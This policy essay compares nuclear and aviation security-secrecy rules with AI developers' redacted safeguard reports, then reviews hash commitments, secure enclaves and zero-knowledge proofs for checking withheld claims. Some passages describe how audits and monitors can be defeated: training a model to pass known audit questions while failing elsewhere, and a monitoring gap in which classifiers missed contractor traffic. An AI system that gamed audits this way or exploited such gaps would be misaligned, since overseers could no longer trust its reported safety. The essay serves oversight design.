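In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad revision of its security rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). A plant could decide how many armed responders it needs, instead of having to keep at least ten. It could rely entirely on local police or other outside forces if the commission agreed. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year.

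The proposal would also relax the rules for handling Safeguards Information. Authorised readers could view it on networked computers with approved protections, whereas the current rules require computers isolated from ordinary networks. The commission thinks those rules treat the material too much like classified information. Easier access could help the people who design and check security, although a networked system gives hackers more ways to reach the information.

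Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), thinks the proposed changes are meant to save reactor owners money. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objects that the proposal would accept attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He also doubts that local police have the training or resources to replace a plant's own guards. UCS does welcome stronger protection for some nuclear fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon.

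The commission replies in its proposal that security would remain adequate and that existing reactors could comply by continuing to prevent severe core damage. But Lyman objects to what else the rule would let owners do. The commission estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and fatigue, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings.

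Lyman can make this argument in detail because the public rules include the ten-responder minimum and the standard for a release of radiation. But readers can't check whether eight guards would be enough at a particular plant without knowing the number of attackers assumed in the protected document.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also reducing its own checks. On 3 April it voted for a security inspection programme that it expects to need about half the previous resources. Plant owners will take a larger part in planning and running force-on-force exercises. After the cycle that ends in 2028, the commission plans to observe a single owner-run exercise instead of running its own. If the annual report then shows fewer ineffective exercises, readers will need to know who designed the attacks before they treat that as an improvement.

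## Sensitive Security Information in aviation and similar regimes

The American government also keeps details of airport security secret without classifying them. Airlines, airports and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens passengers, share them under a label called Sensitive Security Information (SSI). SSI resembles Safeguards Information, the label used for nuclear power, but covers more material, and TSA has a long record of misusing it.

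### What the label covers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) defines SSI as information from security work whose release TSA has determined would harm transport security, reveal trade secrets or confidential business information, or unreasonably invade someone's privacy. Unlike the nuclear law, this regulation protects information for its commercial value.

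The rules on Sensitive Security Information (SSI) list 16 categories, including security plans, threat information, vulnerability assessments, air marshal deployments and research results. The last category lets TSA add anything else that meets the definition of SSI. Another covers screeners' test scores and equipment performance data, with no exception for national totals. These figures are secret unless TSA chooses to release them. Under a similar rule for AI, a classifier's overall miss rate would normally be secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, publishes how many mock attacks the plants it regulates fail to stop.

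The rules apply to "covered persons", who include airport and aircraft operators, shipowners, companies that run booking systems, approved researchers and everyone who works for them. A covered person may share SSI only with other covered persons who need it, for example to do security work, supervise it or give legal advice about it. TSA may require a background check first.

Information in one of the categories is normally SSI even if no one has marked it. A covered person who receives an unmarked record containing SSI must mark it and tell the sender. Many people therefore apply the label, including employees of private companies. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Bill Requires Release of Sensitive Security Information*, TSA once could not estimate how many documents were SSI or how many people had authority to designate them.

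### How SSI can expire or be challenged

TSA can remove the SSI label in writing, but most SSI has no fixed expiry date. Information from TSA's inspections is an exception. If an airport broke the rules, the agency withholds its name for 12 months and then releases it, but never releases the exact gate involved.

In 2006, Congress added more ways to get information released. Under the *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (Congressional Record, 2006), officials must promptly review a document when someone lawfully requests it and release the parts that no longer need protection. Some material becomes available on request after three years if it is out of date or no longer part of a current security plan. The Secretary of Homeland Security can still refuse by giving a "rational reason" in writing, and the law's negotiators expected that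 reason to describe a specific risk to transport.

A party to a federal civil case can also gain access by showing that it has a substantial need for the information and couldn't get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The judge sets the conditions, and officials check the reader's criminal record and any links to terrorism. Officials can block access by showing that it would risk harm to the nation, and can appeal immediately if the judge grants it. This gives litigants a better chance than the citizens' group at Diablo Canyon had when it asked for a closed hearing on the nuclear commission's evidence.

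### Using the label to avoid embarrassment

In August 2008, an explosion at a Bayer chemical plant in West Virginia killed two workers. The plant stood on a river, so port security law covered it and Bayer could claim SSI protection. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act* (2010), the company's chief executive testified that Bayer claimed this protection partly to avoid public debate about the large amount of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, that it stored above ground.

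Congress responded in 2009 by banning the use of the SSI label to conceal violations of the law, inefficiency or mistakes, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that needs no protection. California's SB 53 has no such list, although it allows an AI developer to redact only what is necessary on certain grounds. An explicit ban would make it harder for a developer to argue that a poor test result is a trade secret because customers might dislike it.

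The ban did not stop TSA from misusing the label. The House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (May 2014) reported that TSA had applied the label inconsistently since 2004 and had sometimes used it improperly to avoid releasing information. TSA had also repeatedly released information against the advice of its own SSI office without properly documenting why. Staff of both parties wrote the report, so it is hard to dismiss as partisan.

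John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ran into the same problem two months later. His office audits TSA, which is part of the department. In July 2014 he sent officials a draft audit of computer security at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York and asked them to identify anything sensitive within 30 days. They replied in October, and TSA had marked several passages as SSI.

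Roth appealed twice to the head of TSA and got no answer. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls for DHS Information Systems* (2015) reprints his letters, which give specific reasons for thinking that the labels were wrong:

- Similar passages had appeared in published audits of airports in Dallas and Atlanta, which the department had reviewed without objecting.
- TSA had marked a table of software weaknesses in the sections about itself and the customs agency, but not the same kind of table in the section about the immigration agency.
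- The weaknesses were common to almost all computer systems, and his computer security experts saw no danger in publishing them.

An argument that several harmless details can together help an attacker would not explain why TSA left the third table untouched. In January 2015, the head of the office that had applied the labels finally sent Roth a decision upholding them.

In the DHS Office of Inspector General's *IG Protests TSA's Edits of Audit Report* (2015), Inspector General Roth called TSA's redactions an abuse of the Sensitive Security Information label. He had to publish the redacted version, but he included his objections and sent unredacted copies to the responsible congressional committees. METR can also object publicly when Anthropic redacts too much, but it has no comparable right to show legislators the original.

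The dispute recurred two years later. MeriTalk reports that TSA removed six pieces of information from a summary of the airport audits, although Roth's office had already published all six. One, according to HSToday, concerned warning lights in server rooms at Dallas/Fort Worth that showed batteries needed replacing. An official who can read the full text can therefore catch bad redactions repeatedly without being able to stop them.

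### The air marshal who told a journalist

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights to stop hijackings. In July 2003, TSA briefed its marshals on a possible al-Qaeda plot to hijack planes. A few days later, the agency sent him an unmarked text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels.

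MacLean thought canceling the missions was dangerous and illegal, because the law required marshals on high-risk flights. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done, and then he told a reporter. After the story came out, several members of Congress criticized the cancellations, and TSA put marshals back on the flights within 24 hours. The air marshal service later said its director had never made a final decision to cancel the missions.

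TSA identified MacLean as the source more than a year later and dismissed him in April 2006. That August, it issued a formal order declaring that the message had contained SSI. An appeals court rejected his challenge to the order (Justia, *MacLean v. Dep't of Homeland Sec*, 2013).

The regulations in force in 2003 already protected details of air marshals' missions, as MacLean accepted when his case reached the Supreme Court, so the late label mattered less than it might seem. But the missing label shows how much the system relies on employees to recognise protected information themselves.

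Federal law protects government employees who reveal a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". In *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that a TSA regulation did not count as "law" for this purpose. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency could otherwise escape the whistleblower statute by writing a regulation against whistleblowing. The statute behind the regulation did not prohibit the disclosure either, because it only required TSA to write rules about information the agency considered harmful.

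The government had warned that secrecy would depend on the judgment of each of TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not know the reasons behind a security decision. Roberts called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress or the president to address. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Anthony Kennedy, thought Congress had already prohibited such disclosures by ordering TSA to write the rules.

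The ruling does not help AI company employees, because the statute covers only federal employees. SB 53 protects safety researchers who report a violation to the Attorney General, but not those who go to a journalist, as MacLean did after his official complaints failed.

### The leaked checkpoint tests

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported on 1 June 2015, citing officials briefed on the results, that Roth's undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. If the attempts were a fair sample, the true detection rate was probably between 1% and 12%. However, the testers were trying to defeat the screening, and a department spokesperson told reporters that the numbers in such reports never look good, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect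 explosives, weapons*.

The same day, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson reassigned TSA's acting head and ordered the agency to revise its procedures, retrain its officers and retest its equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe* adds that Johnson would not describe the results because the report was classified.

At least some of the repairs had begun before the leak. East Idaho News' *Undercover investigation reveals crippling failures in TSA security checkpoints* quotes a department statement saying that Johnson ordered changes as soon as he learned of the initial findings, and that several were already in place. The leak probably added urgency and may have led to the acting head losing his job, but the public evidence doesn't show that the repairs depended on it.

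Any harm from the leak is also hard to measure. Officials have not publicly linked an attack to it. The number could have encouraged someone who had assumed that screening worked, but it gave no method for getting a weapon through. Another leaked detail was more useful to an attacker. East Idaho News' *TSA Director Reassigned in Wake of Security Failures* (2015) reports that officers patted down a tester after he set off an alarm but still missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The leak would have informed the public almost as well without that detail.

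Another argument for publishing the totals is that regular official figures might have shown whether screening across the country was getting better or worse. Roth told a congressional hearing that his office had conducted eight covert audits of screening since 2004, and that he could discuss their results only in general terms. TSA had therefore been receiving confidential warnings for about a decade when testers beat its checkpoints 67 times out of 70. A few earlier failure rates had reached the press. In October 2007, for example, USA Today reported that screeners missed about 75% of fake bombs in Los Angeles and about 60% at Chicago O'Hare. But results from individual airports can't show a national trend.

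### Secrets that private companies hand to the government

Airports have to give TSA their security plans. Under another American scheme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, companies voluntarily share what they know about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and water supplies. Congress created the scheme in 2002 because companies feared that anything they told the government would be published in newspapers or used in lawsuits.

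A company must ask for the protection, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides whether the information qualifies. If it does, officials may not release it under the Freedom of Information Act or use it to regulate the company without consent. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses it can go to prison for up to a year. Under similar terms, an AI developer might speak more freely about a gap in its classifiers, but the official it told would have little power to make it close the gap.

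The government had more power over chemical plants. From 2007, sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to report them, and the riskiest had to write security plans for the Department of Homeland Security to approve and inspect. The department protected the plans as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, so only people who had completed training and needed the plans for their work could read them.

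Congress let the programme's authority lapse on 28 July 2023. CISA, which ran it by then, could no longer inspect the sites, require new plans or check workers against the terrorist watchlist. It still held plans from more than 3,000 sites, but had no authority to check whether the owners were following them. A regulator can learn less about safety from its confidential reports each month if nobody can inspect what they describe. The American and British AI institutes face a similar risk, because their access depends on agreements that the companies could end.

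### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who decides what is secret | Who inspects | Who can appeal | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Safeguards Information | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, through its rules and named officials | The commission, partly through mock attacks | People who request documents; challengers in licensing cases | A general description of the attacker; totals of findings and failed exercises |
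| Aviation: Sensitive Security Information | TSA, through its categories; covered persons apply the marks | TSA; the inspector general audits TSA | People who request documents; parties to civil cases | Redacted audits; some details of violations after 12 months |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | The company asks and CISA decides | Nobody has to | Mainly the company, if CISA refuses protection | General warnings that do not identify the company |
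| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | The Department of Homeland Security, through its rules | The department, until July 2023 | Site owners, against the department's decisions | Totals for the programme |
| AI under American state laws | The developer, on grounds set by law | Nobody routinely; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No special route for outsiders | A framework and summaries, with redactions |
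| AI under EU law | The developer, for the public summary | The Commission's AI Office | People whose requests for documents the Commission refuses | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

In the nuclear and aviation regimes, an official can disagree with a company about what is secret. American AI developers decide this themselves unless a state attorney general takes them to court. The state laws also give outsiders no procedure for requesting a full safeguard report, and they don't require a developer to reconsider a redaction after a set time, even if it repaired the weakness long ago.

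AI companies also rely heavily on contracts to control what their reviewers disclose. Because Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separately with each evaluator, METR and Apollo Research have different rights to publish what they learn. TSA's rules, by contrast, impose the same legal duties on everyone who receives SSI, so an airport cannot set stricter terms for a critical reader than for a friendly one.

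### Where the analogy fails

Secrecy about a nuclear plant or an airport is easier to accept because a regulator has approved the plan that the public can't see. Neither American nor British officials have to approve an AI developer's safeguards before a release, so the company that wrote a secret safeguard report may be the only one to have judged the safeguards adequate. The European Commission can restrict a model, but it doesn't have to approve one before release either.

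AI safeguards also change much faster than airport security. Roth waited almost six months for a final answer about his redactions, and a developer could replace its classifiers several times in that period. A ruling on whether the developer had to publish a miss rate might arrive after the system it described had been replaced. An AI regime would need decisions within days and reviewers who could look at the current system as well as the document. It could also keep information secret for much shorter periods, since a jailbreak that no longer works anywhere does not need three years of protection.

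The biggest difference between airport screening and AI safeguards is how easily attackers can test them. Someone who takes a gun to a checkpoint to test the screeners risks arrest, so attackers have few safe ways to learn how good the screening is, and keeping the failure rate secret may deter them. Attackers can test an AI model repeatedly from home, so keeping its overall failure rate secret protects it less than it would an airport.

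Honest outsiders can test a chatbot too, whereas an ordinary traveller has no lawful way to measure how often airport screeners miss a bomb. But testing a chatbot reveals little about account monitoring or the company's threat model, so the comparison with airports still holds for those parts of a safeguard report.

### Proposals for AI

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society. This would give more people access to unpublished information, but if reporting were voluntary, companies would still decide what to report.

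The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and provide the information the department requested. Developers that did not comply would have to keep their models off the market. AI has no licensing regulator, and the bill would create something close to one. It would also concentrate much sensitive material in one department, which would need strict rules on who could read it.

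Two New York proposals deal more directly with redactions. One would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols, but lawmakers dropped it from the RAISE Act. The other, the bill on accredited verifiers, would let the state settle disputes over labels, like the one between METR and Anthropic, if it had staff who understood the material.

Lawmakers who want to copy the aviation rules should adopt the ban on withholding information to avoid embarrassment and the right to request old material, but not the blanket secrecy for test scores. An office other than the one that made the redaction should decide appeals, with a deadline short enough that the AI system is still in use.

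## Ways to check withheld claims without publishing them

Developers could make many withheld claims checkable without publishing anything dangerous. The easiest way is to answer a standard list of questions in every report. More technical methods use cryptography or special hardware to let outsiders test hidden material without reading it.

### Reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. After consulting 23 experts, they chose 28 criteria in six groups: how the test relates to the threat, how its makers built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people scored, and how the developer interpreted the result.

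A developer can meet most of these criteria without revealing anything hazardous. In one sample answer, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. In another, the developer sets a threshold in advance at 60%, the level of human novices. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, and a higher score would call for more testing.

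The checklist also calls for an example question, which can be partly redacted. In the sample, the pathogen and the steps of the answer are blacked out, but readers can still see that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol and is of about average difficulty for the test. If a detail is too sensitive to publish at all, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues do not penalise developers for this.

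METR used a similar arrangement when it tested GPT-5. OpenAI's private answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Readers also need to know how independent such a body is. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to another standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

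*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one company had published enough to meet 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, so its competitors probably could too. None of the three met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the set tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

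Even a harmless detail, such as the format of a test's questions, can change how a reader interprets a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

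STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a full description of a bad test can earn full marks. Its first version also leaves out red-teaming and trials with human participants, which provide much of the evidence about safeguards.

In the AI Security Institute's five-step plan for safeguards, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists those safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular retesting, and explains why all this is enough. The institute recommends showing that explanation to outside reviewers and publishing it, possibly with redactions. METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* lists specific technical questions for developers to answer.

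Most parts of a safeguard report have something safe to publish. This table uses the invented classifier test from the first section:

| Part of the report | What the developer can publish | What it can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The attacker's training, budget and time | The likely routes to a weapon |
| Safeguards | The kinds in use and which users each one covers | What triggers an account review |
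| Classifier test | 30 misses in 500, with 22 of them in one group of 40; 3 misses in 40 after the repair | The questions and the name of the laboratory step |
| Attacks by testers | Number of testers, hours, universal jailbreaks found and repaired | Working jailbreaks |
| Retesting | The dates, and the result that would lead to new restrictions | Weaknesses still awaiting repair |

The hours that testers spent are especially useful. In its example safety case, the AI Security Institute uses an estimate of the effort needed to evade the safeguards to model how much they would deter real attackers, and it has put an interactive version of the model online. If developers published their testers' hours, readers who disagreed with a company about the threat could enter their own assumptions and see how much the risk changed.

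### Labelled redactions and delayed release

A developer can make a redaction more informative by stating what kind of information it removed, why, and whether that information would change a reader's conclusion. In the invented test, the label might read, "We removed the name of a laboratory step because it could help someone make a weapon. The name would not change a reader's conclusion, because the results for this step are printed in full."

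In a risk report under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic said it redacted text that might increase the risk of misuse, or that might reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason, like the Seoul commitments, requires the company to weigh the public benefit. Labeling each redaction would show readers which reason applied.

Readers can't immediately check a developer's statement that a redaction is immaterial. The statement is still useful because a regulator or external reviewer who later reads the redacted passage could show that it was false. Reviewers would also need to agree on which redactions are worth challenging. METR called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should receive, after a study in which it had been reluctant to contest companies' redactions.

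An abstract description of an incident works in a similar way. Anthropic could have published one in August 2026 instead of redacting the whole incident. Such a description should include how long the failure lasted and how many people or conversations it affected, because "a monitoring problem" could mean one hour or 11 months.

Delayed publication suits information that becomes less dangerous with time, which excludes instructions for making a pathogen. American regulators wait a fixed period before releasing some nuclear shipment schedules and the names of airports that broke security rules. An AI developer could promise to publish each jailbreak 90 days after fixing it, which would give other companies time to check their own classifiers, and to publish its training methods once they were two generations old.

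The developer should set the release date or triggering event when it makes the redaction, because otherwise it can always find a reason to wait longer. A delayed release still comes too late to inform the launch decision, and the model may have left service by the time outsiders find a mistake. The main benefit at launch is that staff know others will eventually read what they wrote. They could still be tempted to improve the text before release, but a cryptographic commitment would expose the change.

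### Committing to a report with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer could use it like this:

1. On the day of release, it generates a long random number, *r*, and attaches it to the full report, *m*.
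2. It computes the fingerprint of the two together, *C* = *H*(*r*, *m*), and publishes *C* somewhere that records the date and that the developer cannot edit.
3. It keeps *r* and *m* secret.
4. Later it gives both to a regulator, a reviewer or the public. The reader repeats the calculation and checks that the result is *C*.

Without the random number, an attacker could use the fingerprint to work out the withheld text. Suppose the public version omits only a pathogen's name, and the developer publishes a plain hash of the full report. An attacker could try 1,000 names in the gap, hash each version, and within seconds find the name that produces the published fingerprint. If the developer adds a random 256-bit number before hashing, the attacker also has to guess that number, out of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

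*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a company could commit to facts about its model in this way and later reveal them to a regulator. California already requires developers to keep redacted text for five years. A hash of that text from the day of release would let the Attorney General confirm that a company has handed over the original.

A matching hash shows that the report is unchanged, but the report may have been false from the start. If the developer wrote "30 misses" when there were 80, the hash would still match. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes hashing important records of what AI agents do, claims only that hashing shows a file existed in a particular form by a particular date and has not changed undetected since.

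A dishonest developer could also commit to two reports, one reassuring and one alarming, and later reveal whichever suited it. To prevent this, each release should have a single entry in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes such a log for AI systems that assess grant applications, so that the agency running them can't change the approved settings retroactively. Somebody must also have the power to make the developer reveal the report, since a developer with something to hide could refuse.

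Developers could start using commitments for pass marks now. OpenAI, for example, could have committed to a pass mark for its reasoning monitor before the test and revealed it with the score of 83.8%. Readers would then know that nobody had lowered the mark to fit the result.

Commitments also allow spot checks. The developer in the invented test could commit separately to the record of each of its 500 questions. A reviewer would then choose some records at random, have the developer reveal them, and put the same questions to the classifier again. If the developer had recorded 50 misses as successes, a sample of 50 records would include at least one false record about 99.6% of the time. A sample of five, the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice requires from each test, would include at least one about 41% of the time.

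Some evaluation tools still lack basic protection against edits to their reports. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which sets out a common format for testing AI agents, states that its current software produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could change, though hashes and signatures are planned.

### Running an agreed test on hidden material

An outsider can sometimes check a claim by running a test on material that stays hidden, an approach called structured transparency. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes the goal as getting only the required information to only the authorised person. The system must keep intruders out and limit what the tester can infer from the results. For example, a tester who learns how many of 500 questions a classifier missed, and then how many of the first 499, can work out whether it missed the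 last one. The parties therefore have to agree in advance which results to release.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two early trials with software from the non-profit OpenMined. In one, in 2023, the video platform Dailymotion gave outside researchers imitation data to write their analysis code with. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data, which the researchers never saw. The researchers found that Dailymotion's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

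In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried a more secure method using a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed hash of the software it is running, which lets each party confirm that the software is the agreed program before sending any data. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so it put no real secrets at risk. Once everything was in the enclave, the test took less than two hours.

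*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, points out that this trial could only run benchmarks and required the evaluator to know the model's architecture. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that the earlier trial also used only five rows of the biology data. They report a much more realistic trial, which they believe is the first to protect one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark at the same time.

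In one test, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own hidden questions about harmful content. Both tests kept the questions hidden from Google and the model hidden from the evaluators. Code ran only if both sides approved it, and any part that one side kept secret could use only permitted functions that cannot send data out. The evaluator received overall scores, and the parties then shut down the secure enclave used for testing. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%, citing a 2023 source.

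Both sides still have to trust the hardware. The protection can fail if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude, or if the software has an undiscovered flaw. In this trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied heavily on the manufacturers and on their own checks of the software.

A government institute could test misuse safeguards in the same way, by running its own dangerous questions through a developer's model and classifiers. The developer could not train on questions it never saw, and the institute could publish the result. The institute should ask for a score on each topic, because an overall score could hide a weak result on one of them. It would also need evidence that the copy in the enclave was the system customers use.

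A developer that sees only a score can't fix the weakness behind it, so the institute would have to reveal some of the questions that got through and write new ones for the next test. These checks also depend on companies' cooperation. In OpenMined's early trials, the companies could reject any question, so Beers and Toner suggest legislation to make them accept important research.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

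A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might commit to its classifier and then prove to an auditor that it blocks at least 470 of the auditor's 500 questions, without revealing the classifier's inner workings. The developer could later attach a proof to each decision to show that the same classifier had made it. This method does not require trusting a chip manufacturer, but producing a proof takes much more computation than running the model.

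A valid proof can still mislead. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that knows the audit questions in advance can design its training data so that the model passes the audit but fails elsewhere. In one experiment, a model achieved over 99% accuracy on the audit data but less than 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. They examined nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

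Their remedy is to keep the test data independent of the model and its training data. The developer could commit to its model before the auditor chooses fresh questions, and the auditor should not reuse questions the developer has seen. Fresh questions are expensive in biology because specialists have to write them and check the answers. With an enclave, the auditor can save money by reusing questions that have stayed hidden.

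### What each method can catch

A safeguard claim can mislead readers in at least four ways. The developer might state something false, such as reporting 30 misses when there were 80. It might report selectively, publishing the 94% average but leaving out the 45% on one step. It might use a weak test, with questions unlike those an attacker would ask. Or it might not know about a gap in the safeguard, such as the contractor traffic that Anthropic overlooked.

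| Method | False statement | Selective reporting | Weak test | Unknown gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Only if someone checks the answers | Yes, for results the standard requires | Often, because readers learn how the test worked | No |
| Labelled redaction | Only when someone reads the removed text | Partly, because readers know where something is missing | No | No |
| Delayed release | Sometimes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Rarely |
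| Hash commitment | No, but it exposes later changes | Only if the developer later removes a result | No, but it can expose a moved pass mark | No |
| Test in an enclave | Yes, for the claim tested | Yes, if the outsider chooses which results to release | Yes, if the outsider brings a better test | Only if the test covers every route to the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the claim proved | No | No | No |

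Comparing the number of exchanges Anthropic's models generated with the number its classifiers checked would probably have exposed the gap in its checks. Structured transparency would suit this comparison, because an outsider's program could have counted both in the company's private logs and released only the two totals. The program would have needed to count everything Anthropic's servers produced, not just the traffic the company had thought to consider.
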